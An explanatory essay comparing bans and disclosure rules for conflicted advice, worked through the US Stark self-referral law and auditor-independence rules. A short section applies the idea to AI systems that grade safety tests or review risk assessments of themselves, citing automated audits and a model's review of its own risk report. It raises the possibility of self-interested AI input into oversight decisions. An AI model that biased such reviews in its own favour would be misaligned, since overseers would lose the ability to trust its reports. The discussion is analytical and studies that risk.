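# Banning conflicted advice or disclosing it, and which rule suits AI input into oversight decisions

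## What a conflict of interest is, and the two ways to deal with it

People rely on others for judgments they cannot make themselves, as a patient relies on a doctor, a shareholder on an auditor, or a saver on a broker. An adviser has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by the answer, because that stake could bias their judgment, whether or not it does. Advice on a decision in which the adviser has such a stake is called a conflicted recommendation.

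Lawmakers and professional bodies respond to conflicts of interest in two main ways. A ban forbids the conflicted advice, or the tie that creates the conflict, even if the adviser discloses the conflict. A disclosure rule permits the advice once the adviser tells the recipient about the conflict. Many arrangements fall between the two.

### A risk to judgment

Suppose a doctor owns half of an MRI scanner and earns money from every scan. A patient comes to her with headaches that have lasted a month, and she recommends a scan on that machine. She has a conflict of interest whether or not the patient needs the scan.

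A committee of the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the US National Academies, analysed the idea in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). The chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* distinguishes a primary interest, a secondary interest and the conflict itself. The primary interest is what the adviser's role exists to serve, here the patient's health. The secondary interest is something else the adviser wants, here the scanner income, but it could also be promotion or a favour to a friend. The committee considered most secondary interests legitimate within limits. It focused on money because money is easier to measure than ambition, so rules can treat it more fairly. The conflict is a set of circumstances that raises the risk of the secondary interest getting too much weight, so whether a doctor has one depends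 on her situation rather than her character.

A conflict of interest therefore differs from both proven bias and corruption. If evidence showed that the doctor ordered the scan for the money, the committee would treat it as a different kind of offence, such as malpractice or a kickback, with different procedures. In *Conflict of interest in government*, Fung and Thompson (2024) argue that an official acts corruptly when secondary interests dominate, and that conflict rules guard against the risk of this. An adviser can also be sincere and still go wrong. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's judgments even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

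Incompetence is also a separate failing. *Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, by the philosopher Michael Davis, explains the difference using engineers. An engineer fails in competence when she does not know what her peers would expect her to know. She fails in independence when she knows it, but some pressure or loyalty makes her less likely to do the job as a competent peer would. Similarly, a neurologist with a scanner has a conflict of interest however skilled she is, and a lack of skill alone does not create one.

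Davis also points out that a conflict of interest can cause errors in either direction. An adviser who knows about her own stake may overcorrect in trying to be fair. The scanner's owner might send too few patients for scans, and she cannot be sure whether she is sending too few or too many. So a patient who learns about the stake knows that the advice is less reliable, but can't be certain which way it leans.

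Advisers told they have a conflict often answer that they would never let money influence them. Fung and Thompson call this the "honesty claim" and reject it as a misconception, according to the Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest*. The National Academies committee also rejected it, for practical reasons: outsiders can rarely work out a motive from the many small judgments that make up medical care, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Judging the decision instead of the motive is also difficult. Most patients can't do it, experts may manage it only after the harm is done, and many clinical decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on both sides.

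American courts reason in a similar way about judges. *The Psychology of Conflicts of Interest in Williams v. Pennsylvania* (New England Law Review, 2016) describes the Supreme Court's ruling in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* Under that ruling, the Court asks whether a judge's interest poses too great a risk of bias, given ordinary human weakness, and nobody has to prove that the judge was actually biased.

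The National Academies committee judged the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. The likelihood rises with the size of the stake, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the adviser's discretion. The harm depends on what is at risk, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone reviews it. A doctor who has owned half of a scanner for years, and whose orders nobody checks, would rate high on most of these factors. A doctor with a few shares in a company that makes scanners would rate low, although the committee warned that even small gifts may sway decisions.

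Fung and Thompson stress that rules can treat a conflict of interest as more or less serious than it is. In their example of an overly strict rule, which the Ash Center retells, an education economist could not work on the federal government's policy for student loans because she had not finished repaying her own. Tens of millions of Americans are in the same position.

### The same scan under each rule

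California has both kinds of rule in its statutes, and the Podiatric Medical Board of California prints them side by side in *Prohibited Referrals*. The ban forbids doctors to refer patients for diagnostic imaging, or several other listed services, to a provider in which the doctor or the doctor's immediate family has a financial interest. According to the State Bar of California, the ban dates from 1993, a violation is a misdemeanour, and the law lists exemptions. *Section 650.01*, as reproduced by LegalFix, also bars insurers from paying for a scan that results from a forbidden referral.

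Suppose the ban applies to the doctor with the scanner and no exemption fits. She may still tell the patient to get a scan, but she may not send the patient to her own machine, so somebody else earns the fee and she no longer profits from her advice. (A separate section of the code forbids payment from the other clinic for the referral.) The patient does not need to know who owns the scanner, but the regulator needs to know who holds the shares, whether a husband or child holds them for her, and whether she made the referral. Nobody has to decide whether the headaches justified a scan. The drawback is that the patient may have to travel further or wait longer for a scan that the doctor could have done that afternoon.

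Now suppose the law contains only the disclosure rule. California's legislature enacted one in 1984, and the text in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018) requires a doctor with a significant beneficial interest in a clinic to say so in writing before she refers a patient there. She must add that the patient may choose any other organization. An opinion of the California Attorney General allowed any form of notice that could reasonably be expected to inform the patient in time. Once the doctor has given the patient the notice, the scan can go ahead on her machine, and the regulator only has to check that she gave it.

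The patient then has to correct the advice for the bias that the stake might cause. This correction is called discounting, and it takes more information than the notice contains. Suppose that doctors with no stake would send 30 in every 100 patients with these headaches for a scan, and that doctors who own scanners would send the same 30 and another 15. Then a third of the scans the owners recommend are ones that a neutral doctor would not have recommended. A patient who knew both figures could treat the advice as two-thirds reliable and perhaps ask for a second opinion. But the notice includes neither figure, and even if she knew both, she could not tell whether she was one of the 30 or one of the 15.

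So under a ban the regulator has to identify the tie, while under disclosure the recipient has to correct for it. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991), an earlier report about conflicts among medical researchers, described the choice as one between opposite presumptions. Its "prohibition model" has a presumption against any tie that might create a conflict, and someone who wants to keep the tie has to show that its social benefit outweighs the risk. Its "disclosure and peer review" model presumes that conflicts are unavoidable and relies on openness and colleagues' scrutiny to catch the bias. The two models differ in which ties they allow but use many of the same tools.

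### Rules between the two

The table runs from the strictest rule to the most permissive, very roughly, since much depends on the details.

| Rule | What the adviser must do | What the recipient must do | What the regulator or institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Give up the tie or the advice | Nothing | Identify the tie and enforce the rule |
| Recusal | Notice the conflict and withdraw from that decision | Accept another adviser | Supply a replacement with no stake |
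| Separation of roles | Advise or sell, but not both | Deal with two parties | Police the boundary |
| Payment by a neutral party | Accept pay that does not vary with the advice | Nothing | Set up the payer and keep it neutral |
| Exception that depends on disclosure | Meet the conditions and give notice each time | Read the notice and weigh the alternatives | Check notices and punish a missing one as a breach of the ban |
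| Informed consent | Explain how the stake might affect the advice | Understand, then accept or refuse | Decide what counts as adequate consent |
| Disclosure rule | State the stake | Discount the advice | Check that the adviser stated it |

Recusal means that an adviser withdraws from one decision because of a conflict. The doctor keeps her scanner and her practice, but a colleague with no share in the machine decides whether this patient needs a scan. Davis explains why recusal is only a partial remedy. His example is a researcher who sits on a grant committee and has applied for one of its grants. She can leave the room when her own proposal comes up, but she still judges the proposals that compete with it, and her absence reminds the others whose proposal they are discussing. Recusal can also deprive a committee of expertise. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* describes economist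 Danielle Li's study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health. A permanent reviewer who did related work made the committee over 50% more sensitive to the quality of an application, and Li judged that this gain outweighed the bias.

Separation of roles makes the split permanent, so that one person orders scans and another sells them. A milder version leaves the adviser in place but limits her discretion. For example, the researcher who runs a clinical trial makes many small judgments, including whether the drug caused a patient's illness. The National Academies committee noted that an independent panel often reviews such judgments, and added that the reviewers must have no conflicts of their own.

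Having a neutral party pay the adviser changes where the money comes from but not the adviser's role. The doctor might draw a fixed salary from a hospital that owns the scanner. In research, a company's money might pass through a foundation or a university before it reaches the scientist. At the workshop behind the 1991 Institute of Medicine report, one participant dismissed this as laundering, since everybody knows where the money started. A medical school dean denied that a grant was laundered by coming through the university, but he conceded, when asked, that "Don't bite the hand that feeds you" was a good adage.

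Rules often remove only part of a conflict. California's kickback statute, for example, lets a doctor refer patients to some facilities she partly owns if her return is based on her share of the capital, not on the number of patients she refers. This prevents payment per referral, but a doctor who owns half of an imaging center can still collect half the profit on each extra scan.

Informed consent demands more of both sides than disclosure does. Davis would have the adviser make sure the client understands all the ways the conflict could distort the adviser's judgment, including ways the client has not thought of. The client then decides whether to replace the adviser or accept the risk and take precautions. This assumes that the client can follow the explanation and find another adviser. The Institute of Medicine committee doubted that patients usually meet either condition.

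A ban can include an exception that depends on disclosure. The US physician self-referral law restricts doctors' referrals to businesses they have a financial stake in, but makes an exception for some services that a practice provides in its own offices. For MRI, CT and PET scans, the exception applies only if the doctor tells the patient in writing, at the time of the referral, that other suppliers offer the scan, and provides a list of them (Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, 2024, *Agency Information Collection Activities*). *CMS Finalizes Written Disclosure Requirements*, a note by the law firm Proskauer, adds that no list is necessary if there is no other supplier within 25 miles, and that the condition does not apply to X-rays or ultrasound.

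This rule differs from an ordinary disclosure rule in its penalty. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *New Disclosure Requirements for MRI, CT, and PET Scans* (2010) that a doctor who forgets the sheet can lose the exception and so break the underlying ban. The patient's task is no easier than under an ordinary rule, though the list tells her where else to go. Each notice takes the doctor a little over a minute, based on the agency's estimate of 974,557 notices and 18,107 hours a year.

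Many institutions keep several of these rules and apply them to different cases. In 1990, Harvard's medical faculty divided relationships into those that needed specific approval, those permitted with oversight and those routinely allowed. Another chapter of the 2009 report, *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, sets out the usual sequence. The adviser reports her ties to the institution, which decides whether a conflict exists, then whether she must give up the tie or the activity, and only then whether a plan to manage the conflict would be enough. Even a ban may therefore start with a disclosure, made to an official who can act on it rather than to a patient who has to cope with it. The committee remarked that eliminating the conflict comes early in this sequence but is often the last resort in practice.

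### Advice about AI systems

Some of the people who now depend on advice they cannot fully check are making oversight decisions. An oversight decision is a human decision about an AI system, such as whether to deploy, restrict, retrain, replace or shut it down, or whether it passed a safety test. The overseer is the person or body that decides. Overseers increasingly use AI systems to grade the tests, summarise the evidence and recommend what to do. Any such grade, summary, analysis or recommendation is AI input. Sometimes it concerns the system that produced it, or a closely related one. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of one method used at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how one model puts the model under test through simulated scenarios while a separate judge model scores its behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that most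 of what Anthropic published about its tests of that model was "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision.

A decision from September 2026 illustrates both terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the tests behind the release, announced that the company was deploying the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. That was an oversight decision, and Anthropic was the overseer. The company also kept to its earlier judgment that the risk of catastrophe from the model acting against its developers' intentions was low, and referred readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The review is AI input because it is a Claude model's assessment of a document about the dangers of Claude models. The case resembles that of the doctor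 and her scanner, but the resemblance does not establish that the model, or the company that trained it, has the same kind of stake, or that the review is biased.

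## A ban on referrals: the US physician self-referral law

If the patient with the headaches were on Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, the doctor who owns half the scanner would face a national ban as well as California's. The national ban is usually called the Stark law, after its sponsor, Congressman Pete Stark. *The Stark law, from inception to COVID-19 blanket waivers* quotes his 1989 complaint about "seductive deals promoted by fast buck artists", which he thought would undermine confidence in doctors. Congress passed the ban that year. It applied at first only to clinical laboratories, and *Organizational boundaries of medical practice* dates its start to January 1992. Amendments that took effect in 1995 added more services and extended the ban to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

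### What the law forbids

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, summarises the ban in *Physician Self-Referral*: the physician may not refer, and the business may not bill. The full statute, 42 U.S.C. 1395nn, appears on the Social Security Administration's site as *Limitation on Certain Physician Referrals*. A referral is unlawful if it meets six conditions:

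1. The person who refers is a physician. A stake that belongs to the physician's immediate family counts as well.
2. The physician or relative has a financial relationship with the business that provides the service. This can be an ownership or investment interest, including debt or a holding in a parent company. It can also be a compensation arrangement, which covers almost any payment, in cash or in kind.
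3. The service is a designated health service. The statute lists twelve categories, including laboratory tests, physical therapy, radiology, radiation therapy, outpatient drugs and hospital care.
4. The physician makes a referral, which means requesting the service or setting up a plan of care that includes it. A radiologist's request for a scan does not count if another doctor asked for the radiologist's opinion.
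5. Medicare would otherwise pay for the service.
6. No exception fits.

If all six hold, the business may not bill Medicare, the patient or any other insurer.

None of these conditions concerns the doctor's motive or whether the patient needed the service. *Stark law demystified*, from the surgery-center trade publication Becker's ASC, describes this as strict liability, meaning that intent does not matter.

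Congress already had a law that depended on intent. Anyone who knowingly and willfully gave or took something of value for a Medicare referral committed a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $25,000, according to *Financial Arrangements Between Physicians and Health Care Businesses* (1989), a report to Congress by the inspector general of the US health department. A federal appeals court held in 1985 that a payment was illegal if even one of its purposes was to induce referrals. The inspector general still found the law hard to enforce. A doctor's share of a laboratory's profits looks much like any other investor's share, and prosecutors had to show that somebody meant it as a reward for referrals, whereas under the Stark law they only have to show that the share exists.

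Knowledge does affect the penalty. Medicare pays nothing for a forbidden service, and whoever collected money for it must refund the patient, even after an honest mistake. Anyone who submits the bill or causes it to be submitted, and who knows or should know that the service is not payable, also faces a civil penalty of up to $15,000 per service and possible exclusion from Medicare. A scheme to get around the ban can cost up to $100,000. (Those are the amounts in the statute, which later inflation adjustments have raised.)

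The government and whistleblowers also enforce the ban through the False Claims Act, which penalises people who knowingly bill the government for money they are not owed. According to Becker's ASC's *Stark law* (2026), the Justice Department recovered a record $6.8 billion under that act in 2025, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 lawsuits. These totals cover false claims of every kind, so they are a poor measure of Stark enforcement. Becker's reported on only six Stark cases that year. In one of them, five Florida eye practices agreed to pay nearly $6 million over allegations that included Stark violations and unnecessary ultrasound scans.

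### One scanner, tested twice

Suppose a neurologist owns half of an imaging company and refers a Medicare patient there for an MRI. The law applies because her half share is an ownership interest, MRI is a designated service, and Medicare would normally pay. The company has no publicly traded shares, does not serve a rural area and is not part of her practice, so assume that no exception fits. The referral is unlawful even if the scan finds a tumour. If the company bills for 100 such scans, it loses the fees for all of them. If it should have known that the claims were barred, the penalties could reach $1.5 million at the statute's rate.

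She can't avoid the ban by giving the shares to her husband, or by agreeing with another scanner owner to send each other patients. The statute gives this kind of cross-referral as its example of a scheme to get around the ban.

Now suppose she sells her half of the company, and the four-doctor practice where she is a partner buys its own scanner. The partners put it in the building where they see patients. A technician runs it under a partner's direct supervision, the practice bills for the scans, and patients get a written notice about other suppliers. The partners split the practice's overall profits equally, regardless of who ordered the scans. If the practice also meets the law's definition of a group, the arrangement qualifies for the exception for in-office ancillary services, which covers tests and treatments that a practice provides itself.

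Say each scan makes a profit of $200. She used to earn $100 from every scan she ordered, and now she earns $50. Her incentive has halved, but her three partners, who had no stake in the old company, now earn $50 from each scan too.

### The exceptions and the business inside them

The statute has many exceptions, and CMS can add more by regulation where it finds no risk of abuse. Most of the exceptions limit the physician's financial stake without removing it.

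| Exception | Main conditions | Stake that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded shares | The company has more than $75 million in equity, and the public could buy the shares on the same terms | Usually a tiny part of the company's profit |
| Lease of space or equipment | A written lease of at least a year, at a market rent fixed in advance and unrelated to referrals | Rent from a tenant who may want referrals |
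| Employment | Market pay for identifiable services, unrelated to referrals | A job with an employer that profits from referrals |
| Rural provider | Substantially all of the designated services go to rural residents | A full share of the profit |
| Whole hospital | The doctor may practise there and owns part of the whole hospital, which had doctor-owners by the end of 2010 and has added no beds without permission | A share of the hospital's profit |

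The in-office exception matters most for scans. The case for it is convenience, since a doctor who can X-ray an ankle during a visit can start treatment at once. This argument is stronger for simple tests than for expensive ones. AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs articles explode self-referral myths* reports that a researcher at the American College of Radiology found that almost 75% of self-referred X-rays took place on the same day as an office visit. The college has an interest here, because its members lose work when other doctors buy scanners. But the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, found that patients got MRI and CT scans on the day of a visit less than a quarter of the time, and MRI scans of the brain only 8.4% of the time. So the patient with the headaches would probably have to come back for the scan anyway.

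While the ban was in force, self-referral grew quickly under the exception. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measured it in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012). Between 2004 and 2010, the number of self-referred MRI scans in doctors' offices rose from about 380,000 to 700,000 a year, while other MRI scans in offices and independent testing facilities rose by only 12%. Self-referred CT scans roughly doubled, to 1.45 million.

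In 1989 the inspector general was worried mainly about free-standing businesses that doctors invested in. Twenty years later much of the concern was about machines inside doctors' own practices. This fits the idea that bans displace conflicts, but the GAO's counts start years after the ban, so they can't show how much business moved from one setting to the other. Falling equipment prices also played a part, since they let more doctors who were not radiologists buy scanners, according to the American College of Radiology's *Inappropriate Utilization*.

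A doctor could also profit from referrals by leasing a scanner to a hospital, sending patients there and collecting a payment for each scan. These "per-click" leases are close to the payment per referral that the ban was meant to stop, and the GAO lists them among the arrangements that CMS later prohibited.

### A notice as the price of an exception

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 kept the in-office exception but required a written notice for MRI, CT and PET scans. According to DOTmed's *When physicians have a financial incentive, health care spending increases*, the notice must normally list at least five other suppliers.

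The notice is a weak form of disclosure because the doctor does not have to say that she profits from the scan. The exception for doctor-owned hospitals is stricter on this point. The hospital must require its doctor-owners to disclose their ownership early enough for patients to make a meaningful decision, and must mention the ownership on its website and in its advertising.

The statute lets CMS extend the notice to other kinds of radiology, but not to radiation therapy. A urologist whose practice owns a radiation therapy machine can therefore use the in-office exception without giving this notice, even though the treatment costs far more than a scan and a patient might want a second opinion on it even more.

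The GAO's figures end in 2010, too early to show whether the notice changed where patients went or how many scans doctors ordered.

### When extra care costs the doctor money

The ban makes the most sense where Medicare pays a separate fee for each service, because every extra scan then brings in money. If a group of doctors gets a fixed sum for all of a patient's care, an extra scan costs them money, so the original law exempted services from many prepaid health plans.

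Since January 2021, CMS has allowed three further exceptions for value-based care, in which doctors, hospitals and others work together to improve care or control costs for a defined group of patients. The conditions are lighter when the participants take on more financial risk. The first exception has the lightest conditions and applies where the group bears the full cost of the patients' covered care. The second requires the doctor to risk at least 10% of the value of what she receives under the arrangement. The third requires no financial risk, but it requires more written documentation and regular monitoring.

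Financial risk can also bias advice in the other direction, because a doctor who pays for extra scans may order too few. The rules forbid payments that induce doctors to cut medically necessary care. But this bias could be hard to detect, because a doctor who tends to order fewer scans for all patients may never refuse one that is clearly necessary.

### Does a stake raise use?

The evidence before the ban was mostly about laboratories. The inspector general surveyed doctors and health businesses and matched the answers to Medicare claims from 1987. About 12% of doctors who billed Medicare had ownership or investment interests in businesses they referred patients to. Patients of doctors who owned laboratories received 45% more laboratory services than Medicare patients in general, at an extra cost of $28 million that year. The difference was 13% for physiological tests, and there was no difference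 for medical equipment such as wheelchairs.

These comparisons made little allowance for differences between patients. If doctors with sicker patients were more likely to invest in laboratories, their patients would have had more tests anyway. The Los Angeles Times article *Referrals by Doctors to Own Medical Labs Stir Ethics Questions* noted that the report did not call the extra tests unnecessary.

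Smaller studies from the same decade had mixed results. In Michigan in 1981, Medicaid patients referred by doctors who owned laboratories had 41% more tests than those referred by other doctors. A 1984 Blue Cross Blue Shield study in Michigan compared 20 doctor-owned laboratories with 20 others and found roughly 40% more services per patient at the doctor-owned laboratories. But a 1983 federal study found no appreciable difference in overall use by Medicare patients, although patients of laboratories with ties to a practice had more batteries of tests.

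The GAO used a better design, because it followed the same doctors over time. It identified doctors who began to self-refer in 2009, whom it called switchers, and compared their referrals the year before and the year after. It did the same for doctors whose status did not change.

| Doctors | Average MRI referrals, 2008 | Average MRI referrals, 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began to self-refer in 2009 | 25.1 | 42.0 | +67.3% |
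| Did not self-refer | 20.6 | 19.2 | −6.8% |
| Already self-referred | 47.0 | 45.4 | −3.4% |

The 67% increase overstates the effect of the stake because some switchers had joined a group that already owned a scanner, and a new job can bring more patients, different patients and different habits. Among switchers who stayed in the same practice, MRI referrals rose by 21.0% and CT referrals by 14.4%. These increases are probably a better guide to the effect of a financial stake, though a practice might also buy a scanner because it expects to need more scans.

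The GAO also estimated that self-referring doctors ordered about 427,000 more scans in 2010 than they would have at the rates of other doctors with the same specialty and practice size, and that the extra scans cost Medicare $109 million. Sicker patients do not seem to explain the difference, as the self-referrers' patients were slightly healthier on average. The GAO's definition may explain some of it, because it counted doctors as self-referring if they had self-referred even one scan, and doctors who order more scans have more chances to do that.

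Not every study found an increase. *In-office magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) equipment ownership and MRI volume* analysed Medicare claims for orthopedic practices and found no evidence that buying a scanner raised their rate of MRI use relative to practices without one. A much weaker study, *Self-referral of imaging does not imply overutilization*, polled neurologists and found no sign of overuse, but only 33 of them self-referred.

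The largest effects come from radiotherapy. Jean Mitchell, a health economist at Georgetown University, studied urology groups that had bought equipment for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), an expensive treatment for prostate cancer. Using Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010, she matched 35 of these groups with 35 private groups that did not own the equipment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the share of patients who received IMRT rose from 13.1% to 32.3% among the owners and from 14.3% to 15.6% among the others. Subtracting the non-owners' increase of 1.3 percentage points from the owners' 19.2, to remove any trend that affected both, leaves an effect of 17.9 points. In a second comparison, IMRT use rose from 9.0% to 42.0% among 11 owner groups and stayed at about 8% among urologists at 11 major cancer centers.

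MDedge reports other possible reasons for the rise. Setting up IMRT can cost a practice $2 million, which the owners may want to recoup, and some urologists may believe that it has fewer side effects. Wanting to recoup the money is still a financial incentive. A doctor who believes IMRT has fewer side effects could buy the machine and use it often in good faith, although Mitchell said the evidence showed that it was no better than the alternatives.

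The American Society for Radiation Oncology helped fund the study, and many of its members compete with urologists who own radiotherapy machines. Imaging Technology News (2013) reports that a urologists' association called the data flawed, but the urologists had a stake too. The article also notes that the GAO had found higher IMRT use among self-referrers in a separate report that August. Because the two studies agree, the result is harder to attribute to the funder.

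These studies are good evidence that a financial stake often increases use of a service, though the size of the increase varies widely between services. They provide much less evidence about harm, because neither the GAO nor Mitchell checked whether individual patients needed the extra scans or treatments.

### Did the ban lower use?

Evidence that a financial stake raises the use of services does not show that the ban reduced use. The ban would reduce use only if doctors gave up their stakes, ordered less as a result, and did not acquire new stakes through an exception. A direct test might follow doctors who had to sell their laboratory shares around 1992 and compare their orders with those of doctors who had never owned any. None of the studies above did this. The GAO and Mitchell studies measured doctors who could profit from referrals while the ban was in force, so they are better evidence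 of the harm done by the exceptions than of the ban's effect.

Some indirect evidence on the first step comes from Michigan, which had already banned referrals to businesses in which the doctor had a financial interest. The inspector general found in 1989 that doctors owned a much smaller share of health businesses there than in the average state. A ban may therefore reduce ownership, though Michigan could have differed from other states before its ban.

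CMS cannot easily fill the gap, because doctors' Medicare claims do not show whether a service was self-referred. The GAO had to infer it by matching the doctors who ordered scans with those who performed them. It recommended adding a marker to the claim form. The health department refused, arguing that the marker would be complex to run and that doctors might fill it in wrongly. It also rejected a lower fee for scans that the same doctor orders and performs, partly because doctors might order more scans to protect their income. Members of a group could avoid the cut by having one doctor order the scan and another perform it. A CMS spokesman told DOTmed that the agency expected providers to comply but had no specific data on how many did not.

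### Burden, reform and the position in late 2026

The exceptions keep a lot of ordinary medical business legal, but they require paperwork. A practice may need written leases, signed contracts, evidence of market prices and a pay formula that does not depend on referrals. Because liability does not depend on intent, a missing document can make an otherwise harmless arrangement unlawful. Since 2018, Congress has allowed the parties 90 days to collect missing signatures if the arrangement meets the other conditions. Small gifts are also regulated, and Becker's gives the 2026 limit for non-cash benefits as $535 per doctor per year.

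The Medical Group Management Association, which represents medical practices, calls the law a "major regulatory burden". It wants a simpler definition of a group practice and argues that the rules on pay are out of date where doctors no longer earn more by doing more. It also wants fines only when a forbidden referral caused demonstrable harm. That would change how the ban works, because regulators would again have to judge individual medical decisions before they could fine anyone.

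Some doctors complain that the law favors large hospital systems over independent practices. A hospital can employ doctors under the employment exception and profit from the tests they order, while an independent doctor who owns part of a laboratory may break the law by sending patients there. Doctors told Becker's that employers track their referrals and press them to keep patients inside the system. This is a fair criticism of the employment exception, because a hospital's financial interest can still influence its doctors' referrals. A surgeon in Louisiana also complains that the law stops doctors from sending patients to better-qualified colleagues. But the ban covers only designated services, and only where there is a financial tie, so it does not prevent an ordinary referral to a better surgeon.

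Some reform proposals would loosen the restrictions and others would tighten them. A House bill in 2024 would have widened the in-office exception. CMS, however, once asked for comments on removing tests from the exception if doctors do not usually provide them during a visit, and the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission recommended that some heavy users of advanced imaging get approval before ordering scans.

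In late 2026 the ban and its main exceptions are still in place. CMS proposed a broad set of rules in November and will take comments until January 19, 2027 (Legal 500, *CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule Builds On New Exclusion And Enrollment Authorities*, 2026). The proposal deals mainly with fraud and with who may bill public health programmes, but it could also help enforce the self-referral ban, because its measures include more reporting on who owns health providers (National Law Review, *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule*, 2026).

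## A ban on combining two roles: auditors who sell consulting

The Stark law stops a doctor from profiting on tests that she orders. Similarly, American securities law bars a firm that audits a listed company from also selling that company certain kinds of consulting. With auditors, regulators tried disclosure first and Congress passed the ban after a scandal, so the history allows a rough comparison of disclosure and a ban.

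A listed company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks them and gives an opinion that investors rely on. Anything else the firm sells to the same company is a non-audit service.

### How consulting can weaken an audit

Suppose a retailer pays an accounting firm $2 million a year for its audit and $5 million to install software that values its inventory. Two years later, the software still values unsold winter coats at full price, so the retailer's profits look too high. The audit team should catch this, but they may not test the software very hard if they trust the colleagues who installed it. If they do find the error, they have to report that those colleagues installed a faulty system.

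The consultants may also have decided how old a coat must be before the retailer marks it down, which is a decision for the retailer's managers. When the accounting firm makes that decision, it is acting as management, and its auditors are then checking their own firm's judgment.

The consulting money can also influence the auditors. If they insist on a lower value for the coats, the retailer's finance director can keep them on as auditors but give the next software contract to another firm. A listed company has to announce that it has changed its auditor, which makes investors suspicious, but it can drop a consultant quietly. The $7 million may be trivial to a firm with billions in revenue, but it could be most of what the partner leading the audit brings in.

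The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, covered all of these risks in its November 2000 rule, *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. The rule lists four warning signs: the firm shares or opposes the client's interests, audits its own work, acts as the client's management, or acts as its advocate. According to Baker's *SEC Adopts Auditor Independence Rule Amendments*, an accountant also lacks independence if a reasonable investor knowing all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not judge impartially. The SEC can therefore find a breach without proving bias, much as American courts can disqualify a judge without such proof.

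The SEC said it cared about auditor independence because it wanted audits to be objective and wanted investors to believe they were, since people who distrust a company's accounts are less likely to buy its shares. That belief matters separately because investors can rarely observe an auditor's objectivity directly.

### Disclosure, and then Enron

The SEC first tried disclosure in 1978. Companies had to publish their non-audit fees as a percentage of their audit fees in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. Glezen and Millar (1985) found no sign that the figures changed shareholders' votes on auditors, though shareholders nearly always approve the auditor anyway. Companies may have cared more about the figures than shareholders did. Parkash and Venable (1993), using data from 1978 to 1980, found that companies with a greater need to reassure outside investors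 bought less recurring consulting from their auditors. The SEC withdrew the requirement in 1982 because it thought investors had little use for the figures.

Investors then went almost twenty years without routine fee disclosures, and during that time accounting firms came to rely more on consulting. In 1981 the largest firms earned 13% of their revenue from consulting and similar services. By 1999, according to the SEC, the five largest firms earned more than $15 billion from these services in the United States, about half of their revenue. Consulting revenue had grown by 26% a year since 1993, compared with 9% for auditing. Most audit clients still spent less on consulting than on the audit, but the share that spent more had risen from at most 1.5% before 1997 to 4.6%.

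The SEC at first wanted to prohibit several of these services outright, according to Mondaq. Its proposal drew nearly 3,000 letters, some in favor of a total ban and others against any rule. The AICPA, the profession's main association, negotiated over the text. One of its key aims was to avoid a blanket ban on information technology work, according to *SEC Votes On Auditor independence Rule; Small Firms Protected* (Miller, 2000).

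The final rule was a compromise that barred some services, such as bookkeeping and certain valuations, and let firms sell many others. The retailer's software would have been lawful if its managers took formal responsibility for the system. The SEC relied mainly on disclosure for the services it still allowed. From February 2001, companies had to publish what they paid the auditor for the audit, for financial information systems and for everything else.

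Enron, an energy company, was one of the first to comply. Its proxy statement that spring showed that in 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also advised on some of the partnerships that Enron used to keep losses and debts out of its accounts, and then audited those accounts. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. In November Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

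Andersen had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.) Also in June 2002, WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted misstating $3.8 billion. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later.

Disclosure clearly did not protect Enron's shareholders, but they had the fee figures for less than a year, and most of the false accounting happened before that. Investors also could not tell from the $27 million figure which work involved the partnerships. Companies that paid their auditors a similar proportion of fees for consulting made up a large part of the stock market, and many of them had honest accounts.

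The case for a ban is also incomplete, because nobody can show that consulting caused Andersen's failure. The $25 million audit fee alone gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

### What Congress banned

Section 201 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (U.S. Congress, 2002), part of Title II on auditor independence, makes it unlawful for a firm to provide listed services to a company it is auditing (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines auditors under the SEC's supervision and can add services to the list.

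The European Union adopted its own list in 2014, for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It has applied since June 2016.

| Service to an audit client | United States, Section 201 | European Union, 2014 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing accounts | Banned | Banned |
| Designing financial information systems | Banned | Banned |
| Valuations and actuarial work | Banned | Banned, but a member state may allow valuations with little or no effect on the accounts |
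| Internal audit | Banned if outsourced to the auditor | Banned |
| Management functions | Banned | Banned |
| Human resources | Banned | Partly banned |
| Investment banking and share dealing | Banned | Banned |
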